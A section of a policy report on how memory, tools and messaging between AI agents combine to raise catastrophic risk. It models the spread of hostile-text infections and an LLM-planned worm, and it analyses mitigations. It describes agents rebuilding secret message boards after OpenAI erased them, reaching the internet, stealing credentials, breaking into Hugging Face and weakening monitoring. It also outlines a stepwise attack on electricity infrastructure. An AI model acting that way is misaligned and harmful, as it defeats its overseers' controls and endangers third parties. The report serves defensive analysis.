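The following numbers are invented. Without a messaging channel, an agent's output reaches one other agent a day, because a person forwards a file. A channel raises that to eight. Without tools, an infected agent can only work the hostile text into its replies, which garbles it, so each contact has a 1% chance of passing on the infection. Tools let the agent copy the text exactly, which raises the chance to 5%. Without persistent memory, the infection ends with the session, after half a day on average. With memory, it lasts five days.

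| Features | Calculation | Secondary infections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Tools | 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Messages | 8 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Memory | 1 × 0.01 × 5 | 0.05 |
| Messages and tools | 8 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tools and memory | 1 × 0.05 × 5 | 0.25 |
| Messages and memory | 8 × 0.01 × 5 | 0.4 |
| All three | 8 × 0.05 × 5 | 2 |

Only the last row has a value above 1. At 0.4, ten infected agents lead to about 17 cases in total before the infection dies out. At 2, the number of new cases doubles each round, so one infected agent leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round, provided that enough uninfected agents remain. Adding memory to a network that already had tools and messages would therefore turn an infection that dies out into one that spreads rapidly. This is the clearest way in which the three capabilities could be much more dangerous together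 than apart.

Defenders can use the same calculation. If owners find and clean infected agents after two days instead of five, the figure falls to 8 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.8 and the infection dies out. Running a mix of models also helps. If the text works on only 40% of the agents and they mix evenly with the rest, only 3.2 of the eight daily contacts can spread the infection, and the figure is again 0.8 even if cleaning takes five days.

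But agents may not mix evenly. If one company runs the same vulnerable model everywhere and its agents talk mainly to each other, nearly all of their contacts are vulnerable and the figure inside the company is close to 2, whatever the average outside. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a table of transmission rates between model families for this reason. It also warns that shared causes of failure and limited capacity can shift the threshold, so the number of secondary infections has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be taken from a benchmark.

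The numbers in the example were chosen so that all three features are needed. With other numbers, two can be enough. If agents make 50 contacts a day, messages and tools without memory give 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is enough for the hostile text to keep spreading. People who share files can also take the place of messages between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants with private memories could not contact each other, but their users exchanged reports and other files. An infected assistant put the hostile text into the next document it wrote, and a colleague's assistant was infected when it read the document. In the larger simulations, the text reached 60% to 80% of the agents.

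That attack depends on an outside server. Text tends to degrade as each assistant summarises it, so the attackers had the assistants send every new document to the server, which inserted a clean copy. Strict limits on outgoing traffic prevent this, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that such limits are uncommon, since OpenClaw allows web access to any public site by default.

All of these infections need victims that are AI agents. Guan and colleagues instead built a worm that breaks into ordinary computers, using a language model to plan each break-in. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it, and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In 15 seven-day experiments, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in an isolated network. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but later copies kept returning to machines that earlier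 copies had failed to exploit.

This is the best evidence that an AI system can replicate itself without a laboratory's servers, but it has major limitations. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers had to supply special tools for installing new copies because the model kept making errors without them. In the main experiments, the model also ran on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

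Each copy of the worm has tools and a memory for what it has discovered. Copies on weak machines also send their questions to captured machines with better processors. The worm therefore has versions of all three features, though its messages are mainly requests for computing. It has no central server that a provider could switch off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that defenders can still stop the spread by dividing networks into separate parts, revoking credentials, isolating infected machines and patching. Patching is less decisive than it was against WannaCry, because this worm can look for another weakness. In the tests, it also used published instructions to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

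An infection can spread very widely and still fall far short of a catastrophe. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are a normal accident*, the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that went wrong in 1988, infected 10% of the machines on the internet. Its main lasting effect was better preparation for later attacks. To cause a catastrophe, an infection must also do damage once it has spread. Neither the experiments with hostile text nor Guan and colleagues' worm tested that step.

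### Coordinated attacks on infrastructure

Agents could also set out to do damage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents could gain control of the internet within six to twelve months. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) contrasts this with the *International AI Safety Report*, which found early signs of the relevant abilities but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The two are compatible because Amodei's warning is a forecast about future systems, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes those that existed before the July attack.

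To reach the level of a catastrophe, an attack on a country's electricity would have to go through something like these steps:

1. A person or a group of agents adopts the goal of destroying the supply.
2. Agents break into the networks of many electricity companies.
3. They get from office computers to the equipment that controls physical machinery.
4. They strike many sites at about the same time.
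5. The damage lasts for months, despite repair crews and manual operation.

People can give agents a hostile goal, as the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign did. Memory, tools and messages would help most with the second step. Agents would need tools to break in, notes to track access gained over weeks, and messages to pass on a password or a method that works at several companies. The July attack is good evidence that agents could do this against one technology company. AI as Normal Technology accepts that hacking is unusual among the risks attributed to AI, because agents can carry it out on their own.

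The agents could coordinate the fourth step with a clock, although that step seems to require messages more than any other. An attacker can give each agent a date and time in advance, and the agents never have to communicate again. Messages would be useful if the plan changed, for example because one company discovered the break-in early, but defenders could intercept them.

The third and fifth steps are unproven. None of the incidents described so far involved the machinery of a power station or waterworks. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks that more powerful AI could commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure, but this is a prediction about systems well beyond today's. If agents only switched off a substation, engineers could switch it on again. To cause lasting damage, they would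 have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, in enough places that one region could not help another.

AI as Normal Technology stresses a further barrier, which is that most cybercriminals use simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to carry one out. Better hacking agents would therefore add less to ordinary crime than one might expect. This is little protection against someone who wants destruction, such as a blackout, because they don't need to profit from the attack.

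### Many agents making the same mistake

A large group of agents can do harm without a hostile goal or a plan. Suppose that 100,000 people with equal savings at a bank let agents manage their accounts, and that the bank can pay out 10% of its deposits in a day. On any day, each agent has a 1% chance of misreading the news and withdrawing everything. (These numbers are also invented.)

If the agents err independently, about 1,000 of them withdraw money each day, and the number rarely differs much from that. The bank has enough cash for 10,000 withdrawals, so it never runs short. But if all the agents run on the same model, read the same news and make the same mistake, nobody withdraws anything on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 100,000 withdraw and the bank runs out of cash. The average is still 1,000 a day and each agent is as reliable as before, so testing agents one at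 a time could not distinguish the two cases.

Using a variety of models would reduce the risk. If the customers' agents were divided equally among 20 models whose errors were unrelated, three models would have to fail on the same day for the bank to run out of cash, which would happen on about one day in 1,000. In practice, the errors would be partly related, because agents on different models may still use the same news service. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* also lists shared prompts, common model versions and simultaneous heavy use as reasons failures can cluster.

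This route requires tools and standing permission to move money. It does not require messages, or memory if the same news reaches all the agents at once, though both could make a run worse. An agent that saw others withdrawing might sensibly follow, even if its own model had interpreted the news correctly, and a false entry about the bank in many agents' memories could cause another run a month later. Removing a messaging feature would not reliably stop agents from following each other's withdrawals, because they could learn of the run from a public source, such as a falling share price.

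The step from a failed bank to a catastrophe is the weakest part of this route. A bank can suspend withdrawals, a central bank can lend it cash, and both can reverse some transfers. To meet this report's definition of catastrophe, the failure would have to stop payments across a country for so long that food, fuel or power no longer reached people. That is conceivable if the agents that manage accounts, lend money and order supplies all depend on the same model, but no incident or experiment has come close to testing it.

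### Routes that need few or none of the three

Bengio's simplest scenario, in which a person uses a capable AI to destroy humanity, does not require the AI to have persistent memory, use tools or communicate with other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions could help with a biological weapon, and the person would do everything else.

Anthropic said in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, The Korea Times reports. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, told Harvard Gazette that the most likely source was an open-weight model or a poorly protected commercial one. A company that controls all access to its model can filter requests and watch for suspicious users, but these measures are much harder to enforce once anyone can download the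 model.

Casper's threshold for a major event is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack could pass it and still fall far short of a catastrophe. A disease that spreads from person to person could do far more harm. No one has proven that a chatbot's advice would enable someone to make and release such a disease if they could not have done so without it. But the strict version of the claim requires the chance of this to be zero, and nobody has given a reason to think it is.

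The strict version becomes nearly trivial if its defenders count memory, tools and communication that the human supplies. Any large project needs someone to remember the plan, act on it and talk to the others involved, whether or not AI has a part in it. A regulator could not use this broader claim to decide which feature of an AI system to restrict.

Another route needs neither a hostile user nor an agent. A military system might only examine satellite images for missile launches and report a probability, with no memory, tools or contact with other AI systems. If it reported an attack that was not happening, and officers with minutes to decide believed it, the result could be a nuclear war. The officers would have to trust the system enough to skip other checks. Whether they did would depend on military procedure, so taking memory or messages away from AI agents would not make this less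 likely.

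## Does taking one of the three away lower the risk?

Removing memory, tools or messages between agents should prevent any AI catastrophe that needs all three, but not every catastrophe does. A chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon without all three. Removing one could still lower the risk where agents act for themselves, for example when hostile text spreads from one agent to another. In the worked example of such an infection, removing memory cut the number of secondary infections from 2 to 0.2, but that calculation assumed the memory stayed removed. In July 2026 OpenAI erased the notes its agents had been sharing, and within three days agents had a new message board.

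### The erasure of 6 July

Agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory, OpenAI's store of software packages, for almost eight weeks when it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and started a fresh copy, without the old messages, at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. This unplanned reset is the closest thing to a real-world test of removing agents' memory.

On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about 21:00. Three hours later, agents reached the public internet. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, about 19 hours after those transcripts begin (26 hours by the outside investigators' dating). In the old store, the first stray file appeared on 20 April, and the first note meant for another agent followed 22 days later.

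One explanation is that the habit had survived in the model's weights. OpenAI notes that the research agents behind the new board had been trained while the old board and its route to the internet existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels, and deleting the messages could not undo that training. The agents seem to have learned the general idea of improvising a channel rather than one specific method. Before the erasure they wrote messages in files, and afterwards, when OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs, they wrote them in folder names.

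PHASEONE10841 spent seven hours creating test folders before it started the main board. That fits this explanation less well, since a model with a strong habit might have looked for a board straight away. But agents that came across the board understood its terse messages at once, often with very little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got the missing context from running on the same or similar models, with similar tasks.

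The return could also have been fast because there were so many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, many with impossible tasks and some with budgets for several days. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would think of turning a package store into a message board on a given day. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one thinks of it on the first day is about 95%, even if training has taught them nothing about boards.

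Over the same two days as the erasure, OpenAI also blocked the paths that agents had used to become administrators and restricted the kinds of request they could make. Yet every agent could still reach the new store and had tools that could leave traces in it, so deleting the old memory's contents did not remove the agents' ability to make another. The attack on Hugging Face came after they had made one, so it is not evidence that they could have managed without a shared memory. To test whether the agents rebuilt the memory out of habit or because of their circumstances, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks and an empty store to a model trained before the first board appeared. Its report describes no such comparison.

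### Notes with an expiry date

An owner can also limit what an agent remembers without erasing everything. For each stored item, Ding and colleagues ask what allows it to influence an action, who may use it and for which task, where it came from, and whether anyone can undo its effects.

The simplest limit is an expiry date, after which the agent ignores a note unless someone renews it. In the infection example, expiry after one day instead of five would cut secondary infections from 2 to 0.4, and the infection would die out. This works only if copies keep the original's expiry date, because otherwise an agent that rewrites a hostile note every evening would extend it each time. The drawback is repeated work, since the hotel agent would have to rediscover every few days that a full disk stops the backup.

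Separation keeps notes from one user or task out of another's sessions. It protects private information and stops a false entry from spreading to other users or tasks, but an agent then cannot apply what it learned from one customer to the next. Recording each entry's origin limits the agent less. If an owner discovers that an email was hostile, they can use the record to find everything the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues also want deletion to reach every copy, and no entry to become more widely available than its source allowed. An agent that resets after each task meets these requirements automatically because it keeps no entries.

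There is little evidence of how much these measures reduce harm. In a pilot test by Ding and colleagues, current memory software did not expose some of the details an owner would need to govern it. Routinely merging and updating memories is probably not enough, since planted memories survived this in the experiments described earlier. Letting memories expire can also do harm if it applies to the owner's rules, as shown by the agent that forgot an instruction and deleted emails, so restrictions should last longer than ordinary notes.

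### Fewer permissions, for less time

Taking away every tool would stop an agent from acting, but it would also turn the agent back into a chatbot. Most proposals therefore narrow what the tools can do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It recommends giving agents only the access their task requires, a principle known as least privilege, and limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.)

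Narrow permissions limit the damage whether a bad idea came from a planted note, another agent or the model itself. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the July agents had only the minimum rights needed to install packages from the package store, Artifactory, and could still create folders there. The store was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so even these narrow permissions let thousands of agents communicate. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these environments.

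Human approval can be limited to irreversible actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 15 seconds on each, approving them all takes more than four hours. If only ten are irreversible, approving those takes two and a half minutes, and the person is more likely to read each request. But this measure can miss the start of a dangerous project, because the first steps may look harmless. An agent might post a question on a message board or read a public dataset that happens to contain someone's password, and neither action would count as irreversible.

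A second model can review an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI's coding agent has an optional mode in which another model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the July incident, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens for the package store that were valid for a year. A one-year token stolen at a random point in its life remains valid for six months on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Shorter lifetimes do not help if an agent obtains the key that the system uses to issue tokens, as agents did on 19 July, because it can then make new ones. OpenAI also could not shorten the life of the 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public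 dataset, because they belonged to other people. Protection in such cases depends on other organisations, which may not know about the agents.

### Isolation and identity

To prevent unauthorised coordination, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting messages to intended channels and using single-use infrastructure where possible. Each run would get its own machines and storage, which the operator would discard afterwards. This would remove both accidental memory and accidental messaging. An agent could still keep notes during its run, but no later agent would find them, and agents running at the same time would have no shared folder.

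Isolating runs from one another means that each run needs its own copy of services that agents would otherwise share. OpenAI's reasons for using a shared package store included reliability and safety, since agents that got their software from an internal store did not have to contact public sites. But the store, which was meant partly to limit the agents' tools, also gave them a place to write to one another.

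Closing one channel may also leave others open. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents communicated through at least one other part of the store, the descriptions attached to stored items, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the store. Blocking it early might therefore have made a large difference, but it might also have pushed agents to the alternatives they already knew.

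Identifiers and authenticated channels let a reader check who sent a message, which would make it harder for an outsider to pose as an agent's owner. They also help investigators, because it is hard to tell which agent did what when thousands use the same login. But an authenticated message can still be harmful, and authentication can help agents that are misbehaving together. The July agents introduced signatures themselves to prevent mix-ups during their attack.

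### What agents used instead

Several operators have removed or withheld memory, messages or access, whether or not they knew what agents were doing with them.

| What people removed or withheld | What agents used instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collaboration tool, in some training runs | Notes in shared systems | Rare, but training rewarded it |
| Direct internet access, in OpenAI's research environment | A flaw in the package store | Access to the internet by 26 May |
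| The old message board, 6 July | Folder names in the new store | A new board within three days |
| Pages on the German wiki, June | Backup copies under other names | Messages continued for a few days |
| Stolen Hugging Face credentials, 13 July | No replacement reported | Access to Hugging Face ended |

Removal probably fails less often than the table suggests, because when it works, agents do nothing unusual and nobody writes a report. But the success in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because most of the attack's organisers had stopped running a day earlier.

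Still, tools substitute for memory and messages more often than the reverse. Agents with tools made themselves a memory and a channel, but an agent with only those two could not have made itself a command line. To withhold messages alone, an owner would have to restrict every shared store, and Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, counts databases and code among these as well as files. Restricting access to them means restricting tools. It is therefore hard to remove memory or messages from a capable agent without also restricting its tools. Switching off the feature may be enough with a weaker model, or one that has no reason to look for a substitute.

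### What would be lost

Ding and colleagues note that memory lets an agent avoid repeating work, adjust to a particular user and improve without retraining. Messages let a group of agents divide up a large job, and in the experiments with a central coordinator they also reduced the spread of errors. A company that gave up either memory or messages would lose some of these benefits every day in return for protection against a rare event.

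Taking one of the three away would also weaken defenders. To investigate the July attack, Wijk and colleagues used agents that often managed large trees of subagents, with their hacking filters switched off. They say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without AI. OpenAI uses its own models to search for weaknesses in its systems and argues that other organisations must do the same continuously, because attackers will use groups of agents against them. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such models, but the argument does not depend on OpenAI's word. A rule that took memory or communication between agents away from law-abiding companies would not stop an attacker from using them with a downloaded open-weight model.

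The trade-off varies with the job. An agent taking a hacking test on its own has no need to read other agents' notes, so isolating it mostly adds expense and inconvenience. But a help desk would hardly work if it could not carry a case from one session to the next. The strictest limits therefore interfere least with the work in some of the most dangerous settings.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

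Some people think that none of the three capabilities needs to be removed, because established security practice already covers agents. The July incident gives them good evidence, since agents shared a login, used passwords that people had left in public, and kept running after security staff had seen what they were doing. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital.

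However, OpenAI also says that no organisation should rely on a single control, because agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package store. It wants overlapping controls that fail independently. If an attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. If one stolen administrator key opens all three, the chance is 1 in 10 again. Even at 1 in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 agents would get through if each made one independent attempt.

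In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She said agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes. She wants common rules, enforced uniformly, and models that are not motivated to cheat. OpenAI's finding that its product settings could sharply reduce break-ins gives some support to working on models' behaviour as well as securing their environments.

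Cotra's objection is about later models. It does not show that ordinary security would have failed in July, when several basic precautions were missing. The American agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, which is closer to her view of later models than to the reassuring one.

### Guidance and its limits

All this advice is voluntary. Khoo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the EU's AI Act and NIST's earlier risk framework set out broad principles but didn't examine specific technical measures for agents. They proposed a more detailed framework at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. It lists memory and tools among an agent's components and treats the connections between agents as part of a system's design. An organisation records the risks from each and matches them with controls, applying stricter ones to agents that can do more.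 Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even with several controls in place.

They also considered guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its 2025 white paper on agents helps developers look for threats such as poisoned data and agents impersonating one another. Khoo and colleagues thought this kind of approach was highly complex for developers without security training, and that its controls relied heavily on human oversight.

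NIST started work on agent standards in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* describes a separate NIST proposal to apply existing identity standards to agents that use tools to take actions, but not to systems that only retrieve documents for a model to read.

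That project drew more than 600 responses and led to ten principles, published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide.

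The October advice from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaches its operator's limits. Harm caused by an outsider's prompt injection does not count, so a company applying the definition exactly could classify an attack through poisoned memory as something else. The ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected in December that the advice leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

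### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August plan keeps memory, tools and messages. It puts high-risk agents in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and bars them from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share, and expanding training in which models must resist messages from unverified channels. Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI announced it.

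OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But in October, two of its agents weakened that kind of protection while doing internal coding work. Coding agents need broad access to be useful, so the isolation designed for hacking tests is hard to extend to them.

Anthropic, meanwhile, has loosened one restriction on its product by making automatic approval the default in Claude Code on several plans.
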